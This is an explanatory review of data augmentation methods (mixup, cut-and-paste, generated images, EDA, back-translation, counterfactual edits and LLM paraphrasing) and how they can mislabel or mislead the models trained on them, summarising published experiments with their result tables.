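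TREC is a set of questions sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they ask for. An even blend of a question about what the Milky Way is (a description) and one about the year of Mercury's discovery (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?", which asks for an entity and so belongs to neither original class. Another blend, 90% of which came from a question about the speed of racehorses, became "What is the average speed of a taxi in New York City?" This asks only for a number, but its label was 90% number and 10% description.

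Kong and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 100 decoded sentences for label conflicts. Conflicts appeared at every mixing ratio tested and were most common when the two original sentences had similar weights. In these conflicts, the decoded sentence usually belonged to just one of the two original classes, as the taxi question does, and less often to a third class. Counting the taxi question as a conflict seems strict, since its label is nearly right. Some conflicts may also come from the decoding, because the language model can write a sentence that differs in meaning from the embedding.

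They repaired the labels by having the language model assign a single class to each decoded sentence, which gave higher accuracy than the blended labels at every ratio tested. The next table shows average accuracy over ten runs for training on one example per class and on the full sets of about 5,000 examples.

| Dataset | Training examples | No augmentation | Mixup | inversedMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
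| Yahoo | One per class | 47.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| | All | 69.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC | One per class | 36.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| | All | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| AG News | One per class | 70.1% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| | All | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Plain mixup helped when there was one example per class but lowered accuracy on all three full datasets. The drop on TREC is well within the variation between runs, but the drop on AG News exceeds it. Even inversedMixup didn't beat training without augmentation on the full AG News set. The benefit of mixing examples seems to outweigh the harm from label errors when a model has almost no data, but not when it has thousands of correctly labelled sentences.

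### Pasted objects in the wrong place

Cut-and-paste augmentation keeps an object and its label but changes its edges and surroundings. Dwibedi and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to rely on the edges, and that varying the blending reduces this reliance. They also pasted in distractors, objects the detector wasn't meant to find, so that a pasted edge no longer meant a target was present. They placed objects at random and still got a good detector, but their task was to find particular household products, each of which looks much the same in every picture.

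Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, tried pasting objects at random positions for general categories such as boats and birds. They had 1,464 training images with outlined objects in 20 categories, and trained a separate detector for each category. In a preliminary experiment, random placement did not improve on ordinary augmentation, whichever method they used to blend the edges and whether or not they added distractors.

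They then built a model of where objects belong:

1. They hid the objects in the training pictures and trained a network to predict each object's category from its surroundings alone.
2. For each picture to be augmented, the program drew 200 random boxes and kept those where the network gave some category a score above 0.8.
3. It pasted at most two matching objects into these boxes, choosing the blending method at random.

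The scores below are average precision, out of 100. All the detectors also trained with crops, flips and colour changes.

| Category | No pasting | Random placement | Placement by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 48.8 | 55.1 | 60.0 |
| Boat | 47.8 | 41.9 | 53.3 |
| Bottle | 33.9 | 29.7 | 38.8 |
| Dining table | 61.0 | 45.3 | 61.4 |
| Sheep | 54.5 | 49.9 | 56.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 62.0 |

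Pasting objects in random places lowered the average score by only about one point, but the score for dining tables fell by almost 16. The score for birds rose, perhaps because birds already appear in many different settings. A boat pasted into a living room is still correctly labelled. The harm comes from making the surroundings useless as a clue to what the object is, and that clue matters most when the object is small, blurred or partly hidden.

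Dvornik and colleagues ran two more experiments, on five of the categories, to separate the effect of wrong surroundings from that of artificial edges. They first removed every picture that showed the target category in its natural setting, and trained only on objects pasted at random. The average score fell from 50.7 to 33.8. (The printed baseline is 48.7, but the five category scores average 50.7.) Artificial edges could also have caused this fall, so they next enlarged each object by 20% to 50% and pasted it back over itself. Every object then had an artificial edge but the right surroundings, and the average was 51.6, slightly above the baseline. In this task, wrong surroundings evidently did far more damage than artificial edges.

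Careful placement helped less when detectors had more training data. A single detector trained on all 20 categories at once gained only 1.3 points from it.

### Images from a generator

A generator that takes a class label as an instruction can produce as many labelled images as a developer wants. Many studies use generators trained on huge collections of outside images, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain comes from augmentation or from the extra data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, removed this ambiguity by training each generator only on the classifier's training images.

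The study compared four generators. The variational autoencoder (VAE) decodes each image from a compact code in one step, and produced the blurriest images. DDPM and VP-SDE are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Flow matching learns to move noise towards an image along a smooth path. The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T.

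The six datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two medical sets, DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). Kua and Song added between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images per real one, a ratio written here as a, and averaged three runs. For comparison, they also added the same number of ordinary altered copies, made with RandAugment, crops and flips on the colour datasets. These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies for a = 1:

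| Classifier | Real images only | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching | Ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 76.9% |
| ViT | 58.7% | 59.0% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Swin-T | 58.7% | 58.6% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 42.5% | 47.3% | 51.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |

Every generator lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, the strongest classifier, but all except the VAE clearly improved the other three classifiers. With eight synthetic images per real one, the best generator raised accuracy to 66.4% for ConvNeXt-V2 and 73.1% for ViT. At the same ratio, ResNet-18 scored between 75.2% and 77.1% with the three better generators. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, but the changes were smaller.

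Accuracy on MNIST had little room to improve, and images from DDPM at a = 8 raised ResNet-18's error from 0.42% to 1.01%. On Fashion-MNIST and BloodMNIST, accuracy mostly changed by about one percentage point or less. Results were most mixed on DermaMNIST. At a = 8, DDPM images lowered ViT's accuracy from 77.6% to 72.6%, but VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's from 78.4% to 82.8%.

In DermaMNIST, one class makes up 67% of the real images, but the synthetic images are spread evenly over seven classes. At a = 8, that class falls to about 20% of the training set but stays at 67% of the test set. This mismatch alone could lower accuracy, but it doesn't seem to explain DDPM's accuracy losses, since the ordinary copies were spread just as evenly and improved all four classifiers.

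### What the risk bound explains

Kua and Song also derived an upper limit on the classifier's excess risk, meaning how far its risk lies above that of the best classifier of the same type. Write P for the distribution of real images and G for that of generated ones. With n real images, the limit is roughly

excess risk ≲ [2a/(1 + a)]·M·d(P, G) + M·√( log(1/δ) / ((1 + a)n) ) + other terms

M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the allowed probability that the limit fails. The total variation distance d(P, G) is the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under G. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

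More synthetic images increase the first term and reduce the second. The first term's weight, 2a/(1 + a), is 1 with one synthetic image per real one (a = 1), 1.78 with eight, and approaches 2 as a grows. Going from a = 0 to a = 8 cuts the second term to a third, but that term is already small when n is large. The other terms depend on the training error, on how much one training example can change the classifier, and on how strongly the generator depends on its training images.

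The distance can't be calculated exactly for images, but classifiers can provide a minimum value for it. If a classifier makes 5% errors on real images and 15% on generated ones, the distance must be at least 0.10, apart from sampling error. Kua and Song took the largest such gap among 36 classifiers for each generator:

| Dataset | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
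| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, generators with a larger minimum distance tended to help less. The VAE's images were the least useful on both CIFAR datasets, and the two diffusion models did worst on MNIST. This relationship may be weaker than it looks, because some of the same test errors are used to calculate both the distance and the gain in accuracy. Kua and Song also trained each generator only once per dataset, so chance differences between training runs could affect the ranking.

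The limit is much too loose to predict gains. On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 real images, the second term is of the order of 1/√n, or about 0.005, so enlarging the training set can reduce it by at most that much. The distance is at least 0.03 even for the best generator. Generated images raised ViT's accuracy by almost eight points, although by these two terms alone, adding them should never have helped.

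A simpler consequence of the theory fits the results better. A classifier can't gain more than its excess risk, so one already close to the best of its type has little to gain. When Kua and Song kept only a fifth of the real images in CIFAR-100, VP-SDE images at a = 1 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.1% to 55.4%. With two fifths or more of the real images, none of the generators improved accuracy at that ratio, and even at a = 8 the best gain on the full dataset was less than half a point. The VP-SDE generator trained on a fifth of the data was worse than the one trained on all of it, with a minimum distance of 0.31 instead of 0.08, so the shortage of real data evidently mattered more than the lower quality of the synthetic images.

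### Are generated images better than ordinary augmentation?

Comparing synthetic images with training on real images alone overstates the benefit of the generators. Kua and Song fixed the number of epochs, so a classifier with eight synthetic images per real one also trained for nine times as many steps. A comparison with copies made by ordinary augmentation is fairer because they add the same number of steps. Kua and Song conclude that ordinary augmentation achieves most of the largest gains without the need to train a generator.

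The results at a = 1 are somewhat more favourable to the generators. On CIFAR-100, ordinary copies improved the three weaker classifiers about half to three fifths as much as the best generator did. The copies beat every generator for ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets, and for all four classifiers on MNIST. Better generators might change this comparison, since the study's DDPM produced noticeably less realistic CIFAR-10 images than a carefully tuned version can.

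Generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained on huge collections of outside images, and their pictures can raise accuracy on ImageNet and other benchmarks. But Kua and Song cite work by Geng and colleagues (2024), among others, in which real images retrieved from the generator's own training data matched or beat the generated ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the outside data, and a developer who can search that data may not need the generator. Generated pictures could still be useful when the original collection is unavailable.

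### Augmentations that leak into generated images

Augmentation can also harm the generator through leakage, which means it learns to reproduce the alterations made to its training images. If a fifth of those images are upside down, about a fifth of its output will be too.

Generative adversarial networks can avoid the problem. They pair a generator with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. Developers can apply the same random transformations to both kinds of picture just before the discriminator receives them. The generator's output itself stays unaltered, and it has to match the real pictures only after both are transformed.

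Whether this prevents leakage depends on how often the transformation is applied. Suppose a share u of the pictures is upright, and the program turns each picture upside down with probability p. The share that is upright afterwards is

u′ = (1 − p)u + p(1 − u) = p + (1 − 2p)u

If p = 0.2 and all real pictures are upright, the discriminator receives 80% of them upright. It receives only 50% upright from a generator that makes half its pictures upside down, so it can detect the difference and training can correct the generator. At p = 0.5, u′ is one half whatever the value of u, so nothing stops the generator from producing upside-down pictures. Values of p close to one half are also risky. At p = 0.45, the discriminator receives 55% of the real pictures upright and 50% of those from the same generator, a difference that is much harder to detect.

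## How do edits to a text mislead the model trained on it?

Edits mislead a model mainly when they change a text's meaning but leave its label the same. This does the most harm in tasks that depend on exact wording, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Language models that have already trained on huge amounts of text gain little from the extra variety. Editors can avoid wrong labels by changing the text and the label together, but the model may then learn only the kinds of change those editors made.

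### Why text has few safe small changes

Brightening a photograph by 1% almost never changes its correct label. Text has no equivalent, because even the smallest edit usually adds, removes, replaces or moves a whole word.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning if the synonym fits a different sense of the word. In an example from *EDA*, synonym replacement turns "the back roads of life" into "the backward road of life". In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) reduced such errors by requiring the synonym to be the same part of speech as the original word, so that "back" in "to back the government" can't become "rear". That check would still allow "backward road", because "backward" and the "back" in "back roads" are both adjectives.

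### How EDA and back-translation work

Easy Data Augmentation has one main setting, the edit rate α, which is roughly the share of words that the program changes. For a sentence of l words, the number of edits is

n = αl

The program picks one of four operations at random. It replaces n words with synonyms, inserts n synonyms, makes n swaps, or deletes each word with probability α. For replacement and insertion, it doesn't choose synonyms of common words such as "the".

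At α = 0.1, the program replaces two words in a twenty-word sentence. Wei and Zou, who devised the method, tested rates from 0.05 to 0.5 on five classification tasks and found that about 0.1 worked best. Deleting words helped a lot at low rates but hurt severely at high ones, and swapping words helped less once the rate reached 0.3. Inserting words was the least sensitive to the rate, possibly because it keeps all the original words in order.

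The method raised the average accuracy of two small networks by 3.0 points with 500 training examples, but by only 0.8 points with the full datasets. Wei and Zou therefore recommend 16 edited copies of each sentence for a set of 500, and four for sets of 5,000 or more.

Back-translation rewrites the whole sentence. Longpre and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Translate the English sentence into German.
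2. Translate the German back into six different English versions.
3. Keep the version that differs from the original in the most words.

There is no edit rate, but the last step has a similar effect. Choosing the most distant version adds variety but also makes the meaning more likely to shift.

Wei and Zou considered the risk that an edit makes a sentence's label wrong. They trained a network to distinguish the advantages of products from the disadvantages, then gave it edited test sentences. Its internal representations of the edited sentences were close to those of the originals. They took this as a sign that most labels were still correct. The evidence is weak, because a network that is insensitive to a changed word would also represent the two sentences similarly, even if the change made the label wrong. They conceded that an edit can sometimes change the class, but cited a 2017 finding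 that "deep learning is robust to massive label noise".

### What happens when someone repairs the labels

In *FlipDA*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the harm comes from wrong labels. They used RTE, a set of sentence pairs in which the model has to judge whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise. They took two large language models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, already pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled text, and trained them on only 32 examples.

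EDA lowered the accuracy of both models. Zhou and colleagues then checked the edited copies by hand and found grammatical errors that made sentences hard to understand and changes to key information that made labels wrong. They retrained the models twice, first replacing the mislabelled copies with the original examples, then keeping the copies but correcting their labels.

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
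|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 61.40% | 81.95% |
| With EDA copies | 58.33% | 77.38% |
| Originals in place of mislabelled copies | 59.39% | 80.75% |
| Mislabelled copies with corrected labels | 61.07% | 83.39% |

Removing the mislabelled copies recovered about three quarters of the performance DeBERTa had lost and a third of what ALBERT had lost. Correcting the labels brought ALBERT almost back to its starting point and took DeBERTa above its own.

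One of the faulty copies came from a premise about the first confirmed case of rabies in western Newfoundland since 1989. The hypothesis was that a case of rabies had been confirmed. EDA deleted "rabies" from the premise, so the hypothesis no longer followed, but the pair kept the label "entailment". Another premise mentioned naval installations on Lake Titicaca. A different method, which replaces words with ones that have similar numerical representations, changed the lake in the hypothesis to Lake Havasu. The new hypothesis was fluent, but the premise didn't support it.

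The repair experiment has limits. Zhou and colleagues judged the labels themselves, and they marked any copy that was too ungrammatical to understand as "not entailment". They describe the process as subjective and offer it as an illustration rather than proof. The corrected labels also gave the models new human judgements, so DeBERTa's final score doesn't show that EDA helps by itself. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences, since scores without augmentation had a standard deviation of more than three points in a related experiment on the same task.

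Even so, the results are evidence against relying on a model to tolerate label noise when data are scarce. With 32 examples, a few wrong labels are a large share of the training set. The errors also tend to be of the same kind, because a random edit can easily break an entailment but will rarely create one. A model trained on such copies learns to label a hypothesis as entailed even when the premise no longer contains the relevant fact, and more such copies would reinforce the mistake.

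### Why inference and paraphrase tasks suffer more

The label of a film review often depends on a few words such as "captivating" or "dull". An edit that keeps those words probably leaves the label correct, even if it breaks the grammar. Wang (2023), in *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation*, uses this to explain why EDA works for sentiment but often fails when the label describes a relation between two texts. Two matching questions may stop matching when an edit changes one detail in one of them. For example, swapping two words turns a question about trains from Paris to London into one about trains from London to Paris.

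Wang tested EDA's four operations, plus a mixture of them, on pairs of questions labelled by whether they ask for the same thing. The edit rates were low, at 0.1 or 0.2. Four small networks started without any pretraining, and a fifth model, ERNIE-Gram, was a pretrained language model. These are the accuracies on the Chinese questions:

| Original training pairs | Small networks, originals only | Small networks, with edits | ERNIE-Gram, originals only | ERNIE-Gram, with edits |
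|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 59.6% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% | 61.6% | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| 50,000 | 66.7% | 67.9% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| 100,000 | 69.2% | 71.6% | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| About 240,000 | 74.6% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |

The edits harmed the small networks when data was scarce and helped them when it was plentiful, the reverse of the usual pattern. Results on English questions were similar, but the edits began to help only at 150,000 pairs. Wang suggests that a model needs enough correct examples before the false matches become harmless noise. Longer training may also have contributed, since every model trained for three epochs but the augmented sets were roughly nine to thirteen times as large as the originals.

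The reply about label noise therefore holds for small networks with plenty of data, but not for ERNIE-Gram, which lost accuracy at every size. Its errors suggest that wrong labels were the cause. On the full set, the share of its predicted matches that were correct fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, while the share of true matches it found hardly changed. This is what one would expect from training on edited pairs that no longer match but are still labelled "match".

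Making the edited sentences more natural did not make the classifiers more accurate. In a second version, Wang generated at least 20 times as many edited texts as needed and kept those that a simple language model rated most likely. This version was much better at recognising normal word order. In a test with scrambled sentences, it recovered the original 69% of the time after one swap, compared with 9% for the unfiltered version. Yet classifiers trained with the two versions were about equally accurate. As the lake example shows, a likely sentence doesn't necessarily keep the meaning of the original.

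Back-translation isn't reliably safer than EDA for these tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of it on eight difficult language tasks, again with 32 examples each. One version lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on RTE from 81.95% to 79.66%, a smaller loss than EDA caused. But it lowered ALBERT's from 61.40% to 55.93%, a larger loss than EDA caused. EDA lowered DeBERTa's score on seven of the eight tasks and raised it by half a point on the other, which was judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

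### Why pretrained models gain less

Longpre and colleagues tested EDA and back-translation on three pretrained models with six datasets. They made the same number of attempts to find good training settings for each method. For the pretrained models, the next table shows the average change in accuracy with either method. The figures for the two models without pretraining, LSTM and CNN, come from Wei and Zou's experiments with EDA on a partly different group of datasets.

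| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| CNN | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Longpre and colleagues point out that the three pretrained models differ mainly in the scale of their pretraining, which was smallest for BERT. They suggest that pretraining already provides the variety of words and sentence structures that augmentation is meant to add. To check this, they looked at film reviews that an LSTM could classify only with augmentation but RoBERTa could classify without it. A sample of 100 such reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for random samples. More pretraining therefore reduces the benefit of an edit but not the risk that it makes the label wrong.

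Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, compared EDA with a method that only inserts punctuation marks. The number of marks is random, up to a third of the number of words, and all the words stay in order. With one altered copy per sentence, BERT's accuracy was:

| Training data | Film reviews (SST-2) | Question types (TREC) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 91.10% | 97.00% |
| With EDA | 90.99% | 96.00% |
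| With inserted punctuation | 91.76% | 97.20% |

These differences are small, since one percentage point on TREC's usual test set is five questions. The effects were larger in networks without pretraining, where EDA raised average accuracy from 75.0% to 76.8% with 500 examples but lowered it from 87.9% to 86.3% on the full datasets. Adding punctuation helped at both sizes. Karimi and colleagues attribute the harm to EDA deleting or replacing information. However, they used 16 copies of each sentence at every size, four times what Wei and Zou recommend for larger sets, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm from normal use.

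Neither the type of task nor pretraining predicts every result. Longpre and colleagues saw the largest gains for BERT on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that tests the same kind of inference as RTE. With 2,000 examples, back-translation raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 66.5%. Augmentation mostly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, and with 1,000 examples, EDA reduced it from 73.2% to 71.1%. One explanation they offer is that BERT relied on shortcuts such as the word "not", which often appears in contradictions, and that the edits spread these words more evenly across the labels. BERT was also far from mastering the task, so it had more to gain from extra training signal.

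### Changing the label on purpose

Zhou and colleagues' repair suggests that changing the meaning of a text can be useful if the label changes too. They tested this by writing one extra example for each of the 32 originals, either keeping the label or making the smallest edit that would change it. For instance, changing "rabies" to "smallpox" in the hypothesis about Newfoundland changes the label to "not entailment".

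| Task | No extra examples | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 68.11% | 67.63% | 76.05% |
| Entailment (CB) | 81.55% | 82.14% | 91.07% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 79.49% | 78.53% | 85.58% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 78.21% | 78.55% | 77.68% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 90.33% | 91.33% | 90.33% |

The examples with changed labels helped a lot on three tasks and made little difference on the other two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pairing an original sentence with a changed-label version helps the model learn which part of the sentence determines the label. Their automatic method, FlipDA, uses a language model to fill in blanks in the original text and a classifier to pick the version that best fits each label. It raised DeBERTa's average score on the eight tasks from 77.36 to 80.23. In a comparison on six of those tasks, adding only label-preserving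 versions lowered the average slightly.

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text, made to change its correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected thousands of these edits from paid workers, who had to make a film review fit the opposite label, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

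The purpose was to remove accidental clues. In ordinary reviews, "horror" is more common in negative ones and "romantic" in positive ones, although neither word settles the reviewer's opinion. Workers left such words alone, so each appears equally often under both labels once every review has an edited twin. The word then stops being useful for prediction. These are BERT's results with two training sets of equal size:

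| Test set | 3,400 original reviews | 1,700 originals and their edited twins |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The edits lowered in-distribution accuracy by 1.7 points and raised accuracy on other kinds of text by about four to five points. The drop seems to depend on replacing original reviews with edited ones. When Kaushik and colleagues instead added the edited reviews to 19,000 originals, accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2%.

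They also found that the editing left traces. BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time. The traces should do limited harm here because workers edited as many reviews towards "positive" as towards "negative", so the presence of an edit alone doesn't reveal the label.

### Edits that teach too little

Counterfactual edits have been less successful for inference. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, in which the hypothesis may follow from the premise, contradict it or do neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 original pairs, those pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. They then tested each model on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider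 range of sources.

Training with the edited pairs worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on an equal number of ordinary pairs. One reason may be that edited copies repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained only about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set. Workers also seem to take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so Huang and colleagues saw no clear value in paying for edits as training data.

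On one test, models trained with the edited pairs did worse than even those trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a "not" without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes these failures to the narrow range of the edits. Suppose the premise is that a woman's two children are eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis from "eating" to "drinking". "Eating" now appears only with entailment and "drinking" only with contradiction. Every other word appears with both labels, which removes accidental clues but also useful ones that nobody edited. A simple model trained on this pair would therefore ignore the number of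 children and miss the contradiction in a hypothesis about three children.

Their mathematical model makes this precise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a text have three features: x₁ and x₂, which are reliable clues, and xₛ, which predicts the label only in the training data. Each has an average value of yμ, with its own μ, plus noise of variance 1. An edit reverses x₁ and the label and leaves the other two alone. Averaged over originals and edited copies, the relation between x₂ and the label is

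Cov(x₂, y) = ½μ₂ + ½(−μ₂) = 0

The same holds for xₛ, so the model gives both features a weight of zero. Whether this helps depends on how much information x₁ carries. We measure error as the average squared difference from a model that uses both reliable clues and ignores xₛ. With μ₁ = 0.5, μ₂ = 0.87 and μₛ = 1, the error is about 0.17 without augmentation, about 0.30 with edits to x₁ alone, and zero with edits to both reliable clues.

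To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edited copies of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
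| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Joshi and He found that training on one kind of edit raised accuracy on edits of that kind but lowered it on the others. Training on insertions, for example, lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. When they used more kinds of edit but kept the training set the same size, accuracy on MNLI rose.

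On yes-or-no questions, however, training on examples with replaced words improved accuracy on every other type of edit tested, by as much as 12 points. Edited copies made up only 7% of that training set, compared with half of the SNLI sets. The many unedited examples may have kept the other clues useful.

The SNLI edits also strengthened existing shortcuts. Contradictions were already common among the original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and they were even more common among such pairs in the edited data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%. Better pretraining again reduced the benefit. On MNLI, replacing ordinary pairs with edited ones changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

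Narrow edits may also help explain why sentiment gave better results than inference. A film review usually expresses its opinion in many places, so a worker has to change several kinds of wording to reverse it. A short hypothesis often needs only one changed word. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated larger, looser edits that reversed the sentiment, and these beat minimal edits written by people in some settings.

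### When a few counterexamples make things worse

Adding examples that contradict a shortcut can lower accuracy before it raises it. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) showed this in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, using artificial sequences of ten numbers. In one version of the task, the correct label is 1 if two neighbouring numbers are the same, and 0 otherwise. At first, every training sequence with such a pair also contains the number 2, and no other sequence does. A small network can therefore get every training label right by detecting the 2.

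The researchers then added counterexamples, which were sequences that had a matching pair but no 2. With up to about 2,000 of these, or 1% of the training data, the network improved on sequences of that kind, but its accuracy stayed flat or fell on sequences with neither a pair nor a 2. It seems to have replaced the rule "no 2 means 0" with "no 2 means 1", which is no closer to the real rule. Accuracy rose on all kinds of sequence together only when the researchers added more counterexamples.

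The opposite kind of counterexample, a sequence with a 2 but no matching pair, is easier to produce in real text. For example, a script can write many sentence pairs that share most of their words without one following from the other. In the experiments, these examples taught the network not to rely on the 2, but across all the versions they had no significant effect on whether it recognised the real rule when there was no 2. The network had the most trouble when the real rule was hard to learn.

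Jha and colleagues warn that developers who test only the targeted weakness will overestimate the benefit, because performance can drop on examples the edits were not meant to affect. They also note that their task had one shortcut and one real rule, whereas language has many of each, and that pretrained models may behave differently.

### Evidence on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from before 2022, and direct tests on current ones are scarce. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation has received little attention as a way to fine-tune large language models. Researchers have more often used a large model to write the edits and trained a small one on them. *SALAD* (2025), for example, uses edits written by a language model as contrasting examples in training. For natural language inference, it has the model write only edits that change entailment to contradiction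 or the reverse, and leaves out neutral pairs.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters write counterfactual edits in six languages. In English, 87% to 92% of the edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction when the task was to identify a sentence's topic, but only 43% to 51% did for inference. The classifier can be wrong, so these figures only approximate how many edits changed the correct label. If an edit doesn't change the correct label but the example still receives the new one, the example is mislabelled, which is the same fault that EDA introduces by accident. Adding the edited texts to the training data had mixed effects on accuracy and robustness, and the researchers conclude that flaws in the edits limited the gains.

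## Do language-model rewrites avoid these problems?

Language-model rewrites largely avoid broken grammar, but they can still change the meaning. Many also share one style, add details that the original lacks, or leave out unusual cases. They help most when real examples are scarce, and they usually work better alongside real text than in place of it.

### How a language model writes training examples

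To paraphrase an example, a program puts the text into a prompt (a written instruction to the language model) and gives the model's output the original label. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) asked for paraphrases in "high-quality English" like Wikipedia's. To create a new example, the program asks for a text that fits a given label. The prompt may include a few real examples to imitate (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

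A paraphrase starts from a real text, whereas a new example depends on what the language model associates with the label. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) used a zero-shot prompt to generate sentences that express embarrassment. One result was "Embarrassment can turn your face as red as a tomato." The sentence is grammatical, but it describes embarrassment rather than expressing it, and few embarrassed people would write it.

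Language-model paraphrases seem to preserve simple labels reliably. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) checked a tenth of their augmented texts by hand. All the language-model paraphrases were valid, compared with 95% to 97% of the texts made by inserting or replacing words. Back-translation reached 98% to 99%, but about 80% of its output was duplicates. The labels here were sentiments, news topics and users' intentions, so the result may not hold for natural-language inference, where rewording changes the label more easily.

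Small shifts in meaning are easy to miss. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, gave their language model sample paraphrases of a question about why a film character resigned from the Navy. One sample replaces the resignation with a dismissal, which is a different event. The recorded answer, that he was fired, happens to fit both questions.

### Comparisons with older methods

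Radliński and colleagues worked with GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. They added examples for the five rarest emotions, which ranged from 291 comments for embarrassment to 75 for grief, and then trained two classifiers, LaBSE and DistilBERT. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the five rare emotions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds.

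| Extra examples | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Five exact copies of each comment | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| GPT paraphrases (six set-ups) | 0.256 to 0.388 | 0.213 to 0.307 |
| New GPT sentences (four set-ups) | 0.243 to 0.326 | 0.255 to 0.309 |
| Back-translation with GPT (three set-ups) | 0.293 to 0.341 | 0.313 to 0.348 |
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.377 | 0.387 |

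Every method beat training without extra examples, but so did copying, which adds no new wording. Only one of the six paraphrase set-ups clearly beat five exact copies, and only for LaBSE. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from giving the rare emotions more weight in training.

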